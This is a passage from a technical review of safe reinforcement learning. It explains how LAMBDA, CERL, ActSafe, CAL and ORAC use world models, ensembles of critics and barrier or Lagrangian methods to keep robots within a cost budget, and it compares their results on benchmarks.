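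Vignola and colleagues varied the number of members only on the cart-pole, with 25 seeds. Five members were enough to keep the agent within the budget throughout training. Larger ensembles left a wider margin below the budget and slightly reduced the reward, as expected, since each new member adds a constraint. The cart-pole has only a few observation variables, so the experiment does not show how the required number of members changes for a humanoid or a quadruped.

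## LAMBDA and ActSafe: scaling to camera images and many dimensions

Vignola and colleagues tested the Gaussian-process version of SBSRL on a pendulum and a cart-pole, whose states consist of a few numbers. A robot with a camera has far more to process, because a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers and a new image arrives at every step. Yarden As, Andreas Krause and their co-workers developed three algorithms that learn from such images: LAMBDA (2022), CERL (2024) and ActSafe (2024). All three use neural networks and estimate uncertainty from several versions of a learned model.

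### Why Gaussian processes become impractical

A Gaussian process generalises through its kernel, which usually measures how close two inputs are. This works well for a speed or an angle but badly for raw pixels. When the car turns a few degrees, the pixels change along every edge in the image, although the car is in almost the same situation. One observation would therefore reduce the uncertainty at few other images. A distant pillar may change only a few pixels, so the kernel would treat images with and without it as close. The designer would also need 12,288 Gaussian processes to predict the next image, one for each number in the image.

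The amount of data is another obstacle. ActSafe's image experiments run for 5 million steps, so an exact Gaussian process would have to store a matrix of 25 trillion covariances, about 100 terabytes at four bytes each. Approximations can shrink the matrix, but they still require a useful measure of similarity between inputs. SBSRL's bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, so it would also be impractically large here.

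A neural network learns its own features from the images, and the computation needed for one training update does not depend on how much data the agent has stored. But unlike a Gaussian process, it does not provide a formula for the standard deviation, so the designer has to estimate uncertainty another way.

### Compressing the image

All three algorithms use a type of world model called the Recurrent State Space Model, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three parts:

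- an encoder, which computes a compact state from the current image, the previous compact state and the previous action;
- a transition predictor, which predicts the next compact state from the current one and an action, without seeing the next image;
- output networks, which predict the image, the reward and the cost from the compact state.

Training adjusts these parts so that the image can be reconstructed from the compact state and the predicted next state matches the one the encoder computes after receiving the next image. Because each state depends on the previous one, it can retain information about a pillar that has left the camera's view.

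Once training has produced a usable model, the algorithm can simulate driving with the transition predictor alone, without generating images, so simulation takes little computation. At each update, LAMBDA takes 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps and simulates 15 steps from every recorded state under each of five sampled models. With 100 updates per episode, that is 32 × 50 × 15 × 5 × 100 = 12 million simulated steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps.

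As and colleagues train LAMBDA's cost predictor as a classifier because each step in Safety Gym costs 0 or 1. As the robot gets safer, it records fewer collisions, and a classifier could do well by always predicting zero. They therefore give unsafe steps more weight in training, which also biases the predictions towards caution. For example, if unsafe steps count five times as much as safe ones, an otherwise perfect classifier outputs a probability of 9% where the true probability of a collision is 2%.

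### How LAMBDA obtains its models

LAMBDA trains one world model, rather than five separate ones, and draws variants of it with SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian). SWAG records the network's weights at intervals during training and fits a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the recorded values. If one weight had the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in three records, its mean would be 1.0 and its standard deviation 0.16. Each draw from the distribution gives a complete set of weights, and so another world model.

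SWAG is usually used with a fixed dataset and averages weights only from the last part of training. A reinforcement-learning agent keeps adding data, so As and colleagues use a running average of the weights with a decay factor of 0.8 per record. They record the weights every 200 updates, which is every two episodes, so a record from 20 episodes ago has about a tenth of the influence of the newest. They also raise and lower the learning rate in cycles, which makes the weights vary more widely.

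LAMBDA uses SWAG instead of an ensemble because it needs less memory and computation, but all the sampled models come from one training run with one set of starting weights. On the classification tasks of Jain and Bates, random seeds contributed more to the spread than resampled data did, and SWAG leaves out this source of variation. Its samples may therefore agree too much in unfamiliar situations. As, Krause and Sukhija returned to an ensemble two years later in CERL, and named better uncertainty estimates as one reason for its improved safety.

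### The highest reward and the highest cost

For each starting state, LAMBDA uses not only the largest of the five models' cost estimates but also the largest of their reward estimates. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that

maximises max_m J_r(π, f_m) subject to max_m J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d.

Using the maximum of the models' predicted costs makes the policy cautious, while using the maximum of their predicted rewards makes the agent explore. Suppose the five models predict rewards of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20 for an unfamiliar route, and all predict 14 for a familiar one. LAMBDA prefers the unfamiliar route, provided that the route's highest predicted cost is within budget. If the true reward is 11, new data lower the estimate of 20 and the agent returns to the familiar route. The highest reward and the highest cost can come from different models, so there may be no single model that predicts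 both.

LAMBDA repeats each action for two simulator steps, so a simulated sequence of 15 predictions covers only 30 of an episode's 1,000 steps, and a cost critic estimates the cost of the rest. Suppose one sampled model predicts that the car drifts by 1 centimetre per step towards a wall 50 centimetres away. The simulation ends 20 centimetres from the wall, so the collision can affect the estimate only through the critic. LAMBDA uses one critic for all sampled models, whereas the critic in SBSRL's neural version receives the ensemble member's number and can learn that this member keeps predicting drift. LAMBDA's critic can still account for the collision, because other simulations start closer to the wall and the critic learns from the largest estimate in each case. This raises the cost estimates it is trained on, and the higher estimates spread back to earlier states.

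LAMBDA enforces the constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, as SBSRL's neural version does. The multiplier starts at 10⁻⁶ and the penalty coefficient at 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the policy update gives almost no weight to collisions early in training.

### What LAMBDA achieved in Safety Gym

As and colleagues ran LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with five random seeds, for 1 million steps on three tasks and 2 million on the other three. They divided the rewards by those that PPO earned after full training without a constraint.

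| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Cost per episode at the end (limit 25) | Cost per step during training (limit 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.08 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.90 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.28 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| PointPush1 | 0.20 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| PointButton1 | 0.29 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.40 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

At the end of training, LAMBDA was within the limit on all six tasks. Of the three algorithms it was compared with, CPO exceeded the limit on all six tasks, and the two multiplier methods each exceeded it on at least one.

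During training, however, LAMBDA failed to meet the cost-rate standard of Ray and colleagues on five of the six tasks. It met the standard only on PointPush1, where it had not learned to push the box to its goal. Safety during learning is an open problem, according to As and colleagues.

LAMBDA's average reward score over the six tasks is 1.53 and CPO's is 0.70, but most of this lead comes from the task with the four-legged Doggo. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of only about 1.1 there, so LAMBDA's reward of 5.9 became a normalized score of 5.4. On the other five tasks, LAMBDA averages 0.75 and CPO 0.98. LAMBDA earned more than CPO on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 and less on the other three. Its clearer advantage was that it stayed within the limit on these five tasks, while CPO exceeded it on all of them.

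In PointPush1, the box that the robot pushes blocks its view of the goal. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. Better uncertainty estimates would probably not have helped with the opaque box, because the image didn't show the goal.

An ablation tested the two maxima by comparing LAMBDA with a version that used the average trajectory over five sampled models. LAMBDA found safer policies with higher rewards, and the averaged version failed to solve PointButton1. The averaged version removed both optimism about reward and pessimism about cost, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

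### CERL: a barrier instead of a multiplier

CERL (Cost-Efficient Reinforcement Learning) is the algorithm in the paper by As, Krause and Sukhija that states the every-member constraint as a limit on the largest cost. It made two main changes to LAMBDA. An ensemble of world models replaced SWAG, and a log-barrier replaced the augmented Lagrangian. If C_max(π) is the largest expected cost under any member, the policy now maximises

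J_r(π) + η log(d − C_max(π)),

where η sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. The effective price of one more unit of cost is

η / (d − C_max(π)).

With η = 0.5 and a budget of 25, the barrier's penalty for each additional unit of cost is 0.05 at a cost of 15, 0.1 at a cost of 20 and 0.5 at a cost of 24. The shortcut from the first section gains 3 units of reward for every 5 of cost, so it stops being worthwhile when this penalty reaches 0.6, at a cost of about 24.2. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, rises only once the estimated cost is over budget, so it allows some violations first.

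A large update could still jump across the barrier, so the optimiser, LBSGD, takes smaller steps near the boundary. If the first policy satisfies the constraint, the functions are smooth enough and the gradient estimates are unbiased, LBSGD guarantees that every later policy satisfies the constraint too. As and colleagues concede that these conditions are hard to meet in practice, so the guarantee does not cover the experiments with CERL. The barrier also limits only the predicted cost. If every ensemble member underestimates the cost, the true cost can exceed the limit even when the optimiser works as intended.

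The CERL experiments used Safety Gym's three tasks with the Point robot, with more obstacles than usual, five seeds and 5 million steps. CERL was the only algorithm that stayed within the safety limit throughout training. LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. At the end of training, LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than CERL on the goal task, and both earned more than CPO on all three tasks.

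CERL differed from LAMBDA in both its uncertainty estimates and its optimiser, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) later ran their ActSafe algorithm once with LBSGD and once with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, starting both from the same kind of initial data. The Lagrangian version failed to satisfy the constraint throughout learning, while the LBSGD version had far fewer unsafe episodes and slightly lower reward. So at least part of CERL's advantage probably came from its barrier optimiser rather than its ensemble.

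### ActSafe's theorem

CERL improves its policy within the set of policies it estimates to be safe, but has no specific step for enlarging that set. Before maximising reward, ActSafe works to enlarge the set by spending a fixed number of episodes on the safe policies about which its model is most uncertain.

The theorem covers a version with Gaussian processes. Its assumptions resemble those of SBSRL: normal noise, a known bound on how irregular the dynamics are, and at least one policy that is safe from the start. It also requires that the dynamics and the cost change at a limited rate with their inputs. After each episode n, the algorithm keeps the set M_n of all models that are consistent with every confidence region so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is the highest that any of these models predicts:

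P_n(π) = max over f in M_n of J_c(π, f).

The algorithm then enlarges the safe set. It adds a new policy π if the set already contains a policy π′ with

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

D(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much the expected cost can change when the policy changes from π′ to π. It depends on how far the two policies' actions differ in each step. Safety follows in one line. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f* lie in M_n in every episode, and then

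J_c(π, f*) ≤ J_c(π′, f*) + D(π, π′) ≤ P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

This explains why ActSafe explores where the model is uncertain. Suppose that π′ has a true cost of 15 but a pessimistic cost of 24. With a budget of 25, a new policy may differ from π′ by at most D = 1. If more data lower the pessimistic cost to 17, the limit rises to 8, and the algorithm can certify policies that differ from π′ about eight times as much. An agent that only maximizes reward may never collect these data.

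The first half of the theorem is the safety guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe tries has an expected cost within the budget. Because P_n takes the maximum over all plausible models and not over a sample, this guarantee does not depend on a number of samples. The second half is about reward. ActSafe finds a policy within ε of the best one that it could reach in H enlargements of the safe set if it knew the costs to within ε. This holds once the number of exploration episodes n* satisfies

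n* / (γ β⁴) ≥ (H + 1) T⁶ C⁴ d_s σ_0² / (ε² log(1 + σ_0²/σ²)).

T is the length of an episode, d_s is the number of state dimensions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and σ_0 describes the model's uncertainty before any data. γ is the maximum information gain and β is the width of the confidence region, as they were for SBSRL. C is proportional to 1 + √d_s and to either σ_0 or the largest possible reward or cost of one step, whichever is larger.

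The number of episodes is finite but enormous. The right-hand side includes the factor T⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for an episode of 1,000 steps, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64. Going from 4 to 16 state dimensions, with the other quantities fixed, multiplies it by about 31.

The enlargements can also be tiny. If the next state changes one for one with the action, σ is 0.01 and C_max, the highest cost per step, is 1, then over 1,000 steps D is about 100 million times the difference between the two policies' actions. With 5 units of budget to spare, the new policy's actions could differ from the old one's by at most 0.00000005. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is difficult to implement with continuous states and actions, and they use it as a guide for a practical one.

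### From the worst plausible model to a penalty

The practical version for images replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models. In principle, it should now limit the cost under the worst member. The code instead adds a penalty to the cost at every step and limits

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + λ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ],

where γ is now the discount factor and σ_n is the disagreement among the members about the next compact state. The number λ sets the degree of caution and is not a Lagrange multiplier here. At each simulated step, the code picks one member's prediction at random as the next state.

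This is a confidence-bound constraint that sums the disagreement over steps, and it can give different results from an every-member constraint. In the corridor from the section on constraints, two members predict opposite drifts of 2 centimetres per step. Each member's predicted cost is 75, so an every-member constraint with a budget of 25 rejects the policy. If predictions switch randomly between the members, the predicted cost is close to zero. The disagreement is 0.02 metres per step, so the penalty adds 2λ without discounting, and the confidence-bound constraint rejects the policy only if λ is above about 12.5.

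If the car is instead in a hall too wide for it to reach the walls, both members predict zero cost, and a constraint that every member must satisfy accepts the policy. The penalty is still 2λ, because it depends on disagreement about the state whether or not that disagreement matters for safety. Any λ large enough to stop the car in the corridor therefore also stops it in the hall. With images, the compact state has no physical units, so the right λ also depends on how the network scales that state. Uncertainty estimates in such a space can also be biased.

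Earlier work on learning from recorded data had shown that a penalty of this form gives a valid upper bound on the true cost if λ is large enough. As and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune. The bound in their own proof shows how far tuning has to depart from theory. It multiplies the accumulated uncertainty by

T C_max (1 + √d_s) β / σ.

For 1,000 steps, C_max = 1, four state dimensions, β = 5.4 and σ = 0.01, this is 1.6 million. With λ that large, hardly any policy could meet a budget of 25. A smaller λ makes learning possible, but the guarantee no longer holds.

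The practical version also departs from the theorem by maximising the highest reward that any plausible model predicts, as LAMBDA does, rather than the lowest. This choice matters for the theorem's claim about near-optimal reward but not for safety.

### ActSafe's experiments

In the Gaussian-process experiments, which stay closer to the theory, ActSafe simulates a number of random trajectories from the model and takes the highest cost among them. It incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration on the pendulum and the cart-pole. OPAX, an exploration algorithm without a constraint, and a version of ActSafe that used only the mean model both incurred costs, but both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe.

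As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety when learning from images with randomly initialised networks and no prior knowledge. The agent therefore starts by collecting data for 200 episodes (200,000 steps, or 4% of the 5 million in a run), during which collisions do not count. The claim of safe exploration applies only after this period. On a real robot, these episodes would need a controlled area or a supervisor.

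The main comparison used ten seeds and a budget of 25, and the Point robot had to reach goals, press buttons and push a box. The policy network had 750,000 parameters, whereas earlier algorithms with comparable proofs could handle only simple controllers with a few parameters. After the initial phase, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag, another safe algorithm with a world model. Its reward was slightly below LAMBDA's. The results were similar with the four-legged Doggo, but ActSafe's reward was somewhat further below LAMBDA's.

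Exploration matters most when reward is rare. In three versions of these tasks without intermediate rewards to guide the robot, ActSafe did much better than a variant that followed only the reward, and it violated the constraint once, on the goal task. On a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, the constraint seemed to help. ActSafe solved the task after 1 million exploration steps, while OPAX, which could also explore unsafe states, failed after 1 million and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues suggest that the constraint confined ActSafe to a smaller region, where it found the reward sooner.

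A simulator can replace the initial phase. In another experiment, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of the goal task and then moved to versions with different motors and floor damping. Without the barrier and the uncertainty penalty, the move was not always safe. With the penalty it was safer, but the agent sometimes earned less reward.

The largest robot was a simulated humanoid that had to walk through a field of poles, using images from a camera that followed it. ActSafe violated the constraint far less often than OPAX and made similar progress. However, the benchmark supplied the controller that kept the humanoid upright, so ActSafe only had to learn where to walk. The comparison is also a weak test of safety because OPAX ignores cost.

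### What each extra member costs

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that the number of parameters, the memory and the computation for training all grow in proportion to the number of ensemble members. The computation for planning grows in the same way if every member simulates every plan. Training time can grow more slowly, as it did for the 64 critics of Ghasemipour and colleagues, because a graphics card can process several small networks at once. World models are much larger than those critics, so fewer of them fill a graphics card.

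LAMBDA needed about 18 hours on one graphics card for 1 million steps, even with SWAG in place of an ensemble. Most of that time went into updates, which took about half a second each. A real Point robot could have collected the same data in roughly half an hour, so the limit is computation rather than driving time. An ensemble of five complete world models would need even more computation.

Whether additional ensemble members are worth the extra computation depends on the task. Lutter and colleagues trained models on 500 recorded episodes per task and used them to plan. When the networks predicted a single next state, an ensemble doubled the reward on a task where a ball on a string has to land in a cup. On the other tasks it added at most 20%, which made no visible difference to the behaviour. When the networks also predicted a variance, ensembles were clearly better than a single network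 on every task except the cart-pole. These tests measured only reward, and extra members may matter more when an underestimate causes a collision.

The ensembles also failed on the humanoid. The planner found a sequence of actions that made the simulated body float in mid-air, and averaging over the members did not prevent it. SBSRL's later results with five networks show that ensembles can work on a humanoid, but its agent started from recorded data and had a cost critic, whereas this planner looked only a short way ahead.

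### Sharing part of the network

One way to save computation is to train a single encoder and give each ensemble member its own transition predictor. If the encoder and image decoder together have 4 million parameters and each transition predictor has 1 million, five complete world models need 25 million parameters, while five predictors with a shared encoder and decoder need 9 million.

Sharing an encoder also makes the members' predictions comparable. This matters for ActSafe because it computes the variance of the predicted compact states. If each member had its own encoder, the third coordinate might describe speed in one network and distance to a wall in another, and the variance between them would be meaningless.

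The disadvantage is that the members also share the encoder's errors. Suppose the car has never encountered a glass wall, and the encoder gives an image of one the same compact state as an open floor. All five predictors then receive a familiar input and predict that the way is clear. Separate encoders might have given the image different states, some of which might have produced a warning. Adding more transition predictors doesn't help, because the encoder has already removed the difference between the wall and the floor. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried shared-network designs on their mazes, and these failed under most settings. That is a reason to take this loss seriously, although their networks were critics and not world models.

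### One model in place of several

The method of Filos and colleagues, which compares value estimates from a single model, avoids extra members altogether. For costs, the k-step estimate is the sum of k simulated costs plus the critic's prediction for the state that follows:

V_k(s) = Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} γ^i c_i + γ^k V(s_k).

If the critic predicts 6 for the current state, and the model predicts a cost of 1 for this step followed by a state for which the critic predicts 9, then with γ = 0.99 the estimates for k = 0 and k = 1 are 6 and 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91. These differ, so at least one of the two networks must be wrong. A single five-step simulation gives six estimates, since it passes through all the states they need. The method adds no parameters and takes no more computation than planning with simulated trajectories. Filos and colleagues do not claim that it is better than an explicit ensemble.

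Measuring disagreement between the model and the critic would fit badly into LAMBDA or ActSafe. Their critics learn from trajectories that the world model generates, so training pushes the critic to agree with the model. If the model leaves out a pillar, the critic learns from simulations without the pillar, and all the estimates agree on a cost that is too low. Disagreement is more informative when the critic learns from real experience. SWAG, the other option that needs little compute, does not have this problem, but it still draws all its models from one training run.

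### Thousands of simulators

Another way to save time is to run the environment faster. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, run between 2,000 and 8,000 copies of a simulated task at once and update the policy after ten steps in each. Their algorithms, which include CPO, learn from the measured cost of the current policy, add a margin for measurement error, and use no ensemble.

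The short runs make it hard to measure the cost of an episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and all copies start together, no episode finishes in most updates, and earlier policies produced most of the cost of those that do finish. Lim and Yoo therefore start groups of copies at different points of the episode. With 2,000 copies, 100 groups of 20 each cover a different ten-step segment. The sum of the groups' average costs estimates the cost of a whole episode. Some bias remains because earlier policies determined each segment's starting state, and a learned correction accounts for this.

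Let X_e be the cost in copy e multiplied by the number of groups, so that the average of X_e over the E copies is the estimated cost of an episode. If S is the standard deviation of X_e and R its largest possible value, the true expectation exceeds the estimate by more than

√(2S² ln(2/δ) / E) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(E − 1))

with probability at most δ. For S = 80, R = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 9.2 with 2,000 copies and 3.5 with 8,000. Lim and Yoo add it to the estimated cost before comparing it with the budget. Their results for CPO with the Car robot show a similar pattern, averaged over eight seeds, with a limit of 25:

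| Copies | Cost without margin | Reward without margin | Cost with margin | Reward with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 28.6 | 25.1 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| 4,000 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| 8,000 | 26.5 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 29.6 |

Without the margin, the cost stays above the limit however many copies run. Adding the margin makes the policy too cautious at first, but the loss of reward shrinks as the number of copies grows. Training with 8,000 copies reached rewards comparable to those of ordinary training in much less time. For the same total number of steps, however, parallel training generally earned lower rewards.

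The margin accounts for chance variation in a measurement that the agent can repeat as often as it likes, whereas an ensemble's disagreement reflects uncertainty about the cost of something the agent has not tried. A robot that cannot safely undergo thousands of collisions has to predict such costs. In a simulator, the agent can largely measure costs instead of predicting them, but the policy then encounters the real robot's dynamics only after training.

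Even in the simulator, the margin worked less well when a learned critic estimated the cost. For the Car robot, the average cost with the margin was 22.2 at 2,000 copies, 25.8 at 4,000 and 26.4 at 8,000. More copies reduce the sampling error, and the margin shrinks with it, but the critic's own error remains. Lim and Yoo note that their margin does not cover that error.

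## CAL, ORAC and COX-Q: ensembles of cost critics

An ensemble of cost critics can estimate part of the error that Lim and Yoo's margin leaves out. CAL, ORAC and COX-Q train such ensembles without a dynamics model, so they learn only from steps the agent has taken. All three are off-policy algorithms that store each step in a replay buffer and train on it many times, which reduces collisions but makes the cost estimates less reliable.

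### Old data and low estimates

Suppose the replay buffer holds thousands of passes by a pillar at 1 or 2 metres per second, and the current policy would pass it at 3. The training target for an old step includes the critic's estimate for the next state and the action the current policy would choose there, which may not appear in the buffer. If the true future cost at 3 metres per second is 6 but the critic estimates 2, an old step without a collision has a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 instead of 5.94.

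Because the policy favours actions with low cost estimates, underestimates are more common than overestimates. An algorithm that learns only from its current policy's data would soon drive at 3 metres per second and record the collisions, but one that makes 20 training updates per real step can spread the error to many other states before it records any.

Costs are also rare in the data. If the car touches something in 2.5% of its steps, a training batch of 256 steps contains about six with a cost. The critic nevertheless has to be accurate in absolute terms. Off-policy methods compare its estimate with a converted budget,

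d = d_episode × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of steps in an episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, which introduced COX-Q, uses a limit of 10 per episode in its navigation tasks, with T = 400 and γ = 0.975. The converted budget is 1.0, so an underestimate of 0.3 hides almost a third of it.

### CAL's upper bound on cost

CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), which Wu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, replaces the critic's estimate with an upper confidence bound. With E critics, the bound is

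Q_UCB(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) + k S(s, a),

where Q̄ is the critics' average and S is their disagreement. Each critic has its own target network, so their disagreement can travel back through the targets to earlier states.

The algorithm computes the bound for each state and action, averages it over a batch and compares the result with the budget. This can be stricter than measuring disagreement about the policy as a whole, for the same reason as taking the worst critic separately for each action. Suppose one critic estimates costs of 10 and 30 at two states, and another estimates 30 and 10. Both critics average 20, so they agree about the overall cost, but with k = 0.5 the averaged bound is 25.

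Wu and colleagues use six critics in Safety Gym and four in a set of walking and running tasks. They set k to 0.5 everywhere except in PointPush1, where it is 0.8. Both values give small margins. If six estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest is on average about 1.5 measured standard deviations above their mean, so k = 0.5 adds about a third of the margin that would come from requiring every critic's estimate to satisfy the constraint.

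### Steadying the policy near the budget

CAL's second component is the augmented Lagrangian that LAMBDA and the neural version of SBSRL also use. It gives the cost a weight of max(0, λ + ρg), where g in CAL is the batch average of the upper bound minus the budget. With a converted budget of 2.5, λ = 0.5 and ρ = 10 (the value Wu and colleagues use on most tasks), a bound of 2.6 immediately raises the weight to 1.5. A bound of 2.46 lowers it to 0.1, and at 2.45 or below the weight is zero, so the update only improves reward. An ordinary multiplier would apply a weight of 0.5 in all three cases and push an already safe policy towards even lower costs.

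Wu and colleagues support this with an argument from physics. They define an energy from the squared speeds at which the policy and the multiplier change during training, and prove that it falls steadily near a locally optimal policy if ρ is large enough, so the policy oscillates less around that optimum over time. The proof assumes continuous time and treats the estimated reward and cost as fixed functions of the policy, whereas real critics keep changing as they learn. It also doesn't specify how large ρ must be, and the experiments use values from 10 to 1,000.

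The two components help each other. A steadier policy collects data in a smaller region, where the critics' estimates converge. This brings the bound closer to the true cost, so the policy can use more of its budget. On two example tasks, the disagreement shrank towards zero and the overestimate shrank with it. On one of them, PointButton2, the bound did not exceed the true cost early in training, so it gave no protection when the agent had learned least. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely costs occur in that task.

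### CAL's results

The Safety Gym comparison used five tasks, the Point and Car robots, and six random seeds. CAL trained for 100,000 to 300,000 steps per task. It earned more reward with fewer violations than three earlier off-policy algorithms trained for the same number of steps. Five on-policy algorithms, which learn only from their current policy's data, trained for 5 million steps, or 17 to 50 times as many as CAL. CAL matched the reward of the best on-policy algorithm on most tasks, although one, IPO, earned more on several Safety Gym tasks. None of the five satisfied the constraint on every task.

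CAL also made 20 training updates per step on most tasks, while most of the off-policy baselines ran at their lower default rates. Wu and colleagues therefore ran those baselines with up to 20 updates per step on two tasks. The baselines' rewards improved but their constraint satisfaction did not, so extra updates alone do not explain CAL's better safety on those tasks.

Several ablations show how much each setting matters:

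| Setting | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier k | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | Higher values lower the cost, but too high a value also lowers the reward. With k = 0 the policy never settles within the budget on PointButton2 and CarButton1. |
| Strength ρ | 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | With ρ = 0 the policy oscillates severely. Higher values steady it but slow the growth of reward. |
| Critics E | 2, 4, 6, 8 | More critics generally lower the cost. The effect is small on Hopper and PointButton2 and larger on the harder CarButton2. |

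Wu and colleagues also ran the upper bound without the augmented Lagrangian. On these two tasks, this version violated the constraint more often during training with k = 2 than CAL did with k = 0.5. The steadier optimisation from the augmented Lagrangian therefore reduced violations more than quadrupling the margin did.

CAL has also run on a commercial advertising platform, where it set bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The policy had to maximise the advertisers' total payments while giving each a target return on investment, and the platform updated it only once a week. In the first week CAL missed the target return in 30.6% of cases, slightly more than the lowest baseline's 30.4%. In the fourth week it brought in 226 units of payment, against 96 for the best baseline, and missed the target in 17.3% of cases, against 19.5% for that baseline. CAL made a better trade-off than the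 other methods, but its failure rate would be unacceptable if the constraint were avoiding collisions.

### A bad tail from chance or from ignorance

CAL limits expected cost, so it permits a policy whose cost is usually low but occasionally very high. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GuardedMaze, a small grid with two paths to a goal. The long path always costs 4. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and a guard is present in 15% of episodes. The short path's expected cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which meets the limit of 5.

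Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.25, the worst quarter of episodes on the short path is made up of the 15% of all episodes that have a cost of 20 and another 10% that have a cost of 2, so CVaR is (0.15 × 20 + 0.10 × 2) / 0.25 = 12.8.

| Share of worst episodes | CVaR of the short path | CVaR of the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 4.7 | 4 |
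| 50% | 7.4 | 4 |
| 25% | 12.8 | 4 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 |

A limit of 5 on CVaR therefore rules out the short path at any of the three smaller shares. It is also stricter than requiring 95% of episodes to stay within the limit. If the guard appeared in only 4% of episodes, the other 96% would cost 2 and meet the limit, but the worst 5% would still average 16.4.

To estimate CVaR, a critic has to predict the distribution of costs, not just the mean. A quantile critic has several outputs, each predicting a different quantile. For the 90% quantile, training penalises a prediction below the observed target nine times as heavily as one equally far above it, so the output settles where about 90% of the targets lie below it. With 32 quantiles, the average of the 16 highest approximates the CVaR of the worst half.

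The guard is a matter of chance, and driving the short path a thousand times would not make it safer. A high estimate can also come from ignorance. Suppose three critics each predict four equally likely costs for two routes:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 2, 2, 2, 20 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Critic 2 | 2, 2, 2, 20 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Critic 3 | 2, 2, 2, 20 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Average cost | 6.5 | 6 |
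| Disagreement | 0 | 3.3 |
| CVaR of the worst quarter, from the average critic | 20 | 6 |

With a limit of 8, a confidence bound with k = 1 gives 6.5 for route A and 9.3 for route B, so it permits A and rejects B. A limit on CVaR rejects A and permits B. More data will reduce the critics' disagreement about B but will not remove A's tail. An agent that needs protection from both risks has to measure critic disagreement and tail risk separately.

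Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), one of CAL's baselines, limits CVaR. Its original version estimated the variance of the cost with a separate learned critic. Wu and colleagues found this less stable than taking the variance across an ensemble, and suggested that the instability was one reason for WCSAC's weaker results. But the two methods cover different risks, because WCSAC's variance is aleatoric and the ensemble's is epistemic.

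### ORAC explores on a lower bound

ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), by McCarthy and colleagues, adds exploration to WCSAC so that a cautious agent still collects the data needed to correct overestimates of cost. It has two policies. The target policy, which the agent will eventually use, learns with WCSAC's limit on CVaR. A separate exploration policy chooses the actions during training.

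ORAC's exploration policy is optimistic about both reward and cost. It adds a multiple of the disagreement between two reward critics to their average estimate. For cost, it subtracts a multiple β_C of the cost critics' disagreement from each quantile, then averages the worst quantiles. With β_C = 1, route A's tail estimate stays at 20, while route B's drops from 6 to 2.7. ORAC can therefore explore route B, where the risk comes from limited knowledge, while still treating route A as risky because its cost varies by chance. CAL would add the disagreement instead of subtracting it.

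At each step, ORAC computes the direction in which a small change in the action would most increase the optimistic reward minus the weighted optimistic cost. It then shifts the centre of the policy's action distribution in that direction by a limited distance that shrinks to zero over training. The weight on cost falls when the lower bound on cost is below the limit and rises when the bound is above it.

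In GuardedMaze, McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten seeds and two cost critics, and limited the cost in the worst 5% of episodes. With a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. With a 10% chance, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. A version that limited only the average cost took the short path every time.

ORAC also needed fewer steps on average, 230,000 against WCSAC's 308,000 at the higher guard probability, but these averages count every failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs must have averaged about 180,000, so ORAC's lower average there came from having fewer failed runs, not faster successful ones. At the lower probability, ORAC's successful runs were also faster, averaging about 204,000 steps against WCSAC's 250,000.

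On larger tasks the differences were smaller. In Safety-Gymnasium's PointGoal1, with a limit of 10 on the worst half of episodes, ORAC's reward was 34.2 and WCSAC's was 33.8, and both met the limit. In a simulation of a building that must stay comfortable through power cuts, ORAC's reward was about 8% better, and both again met the limit. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy after training.

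### From two critics to eight

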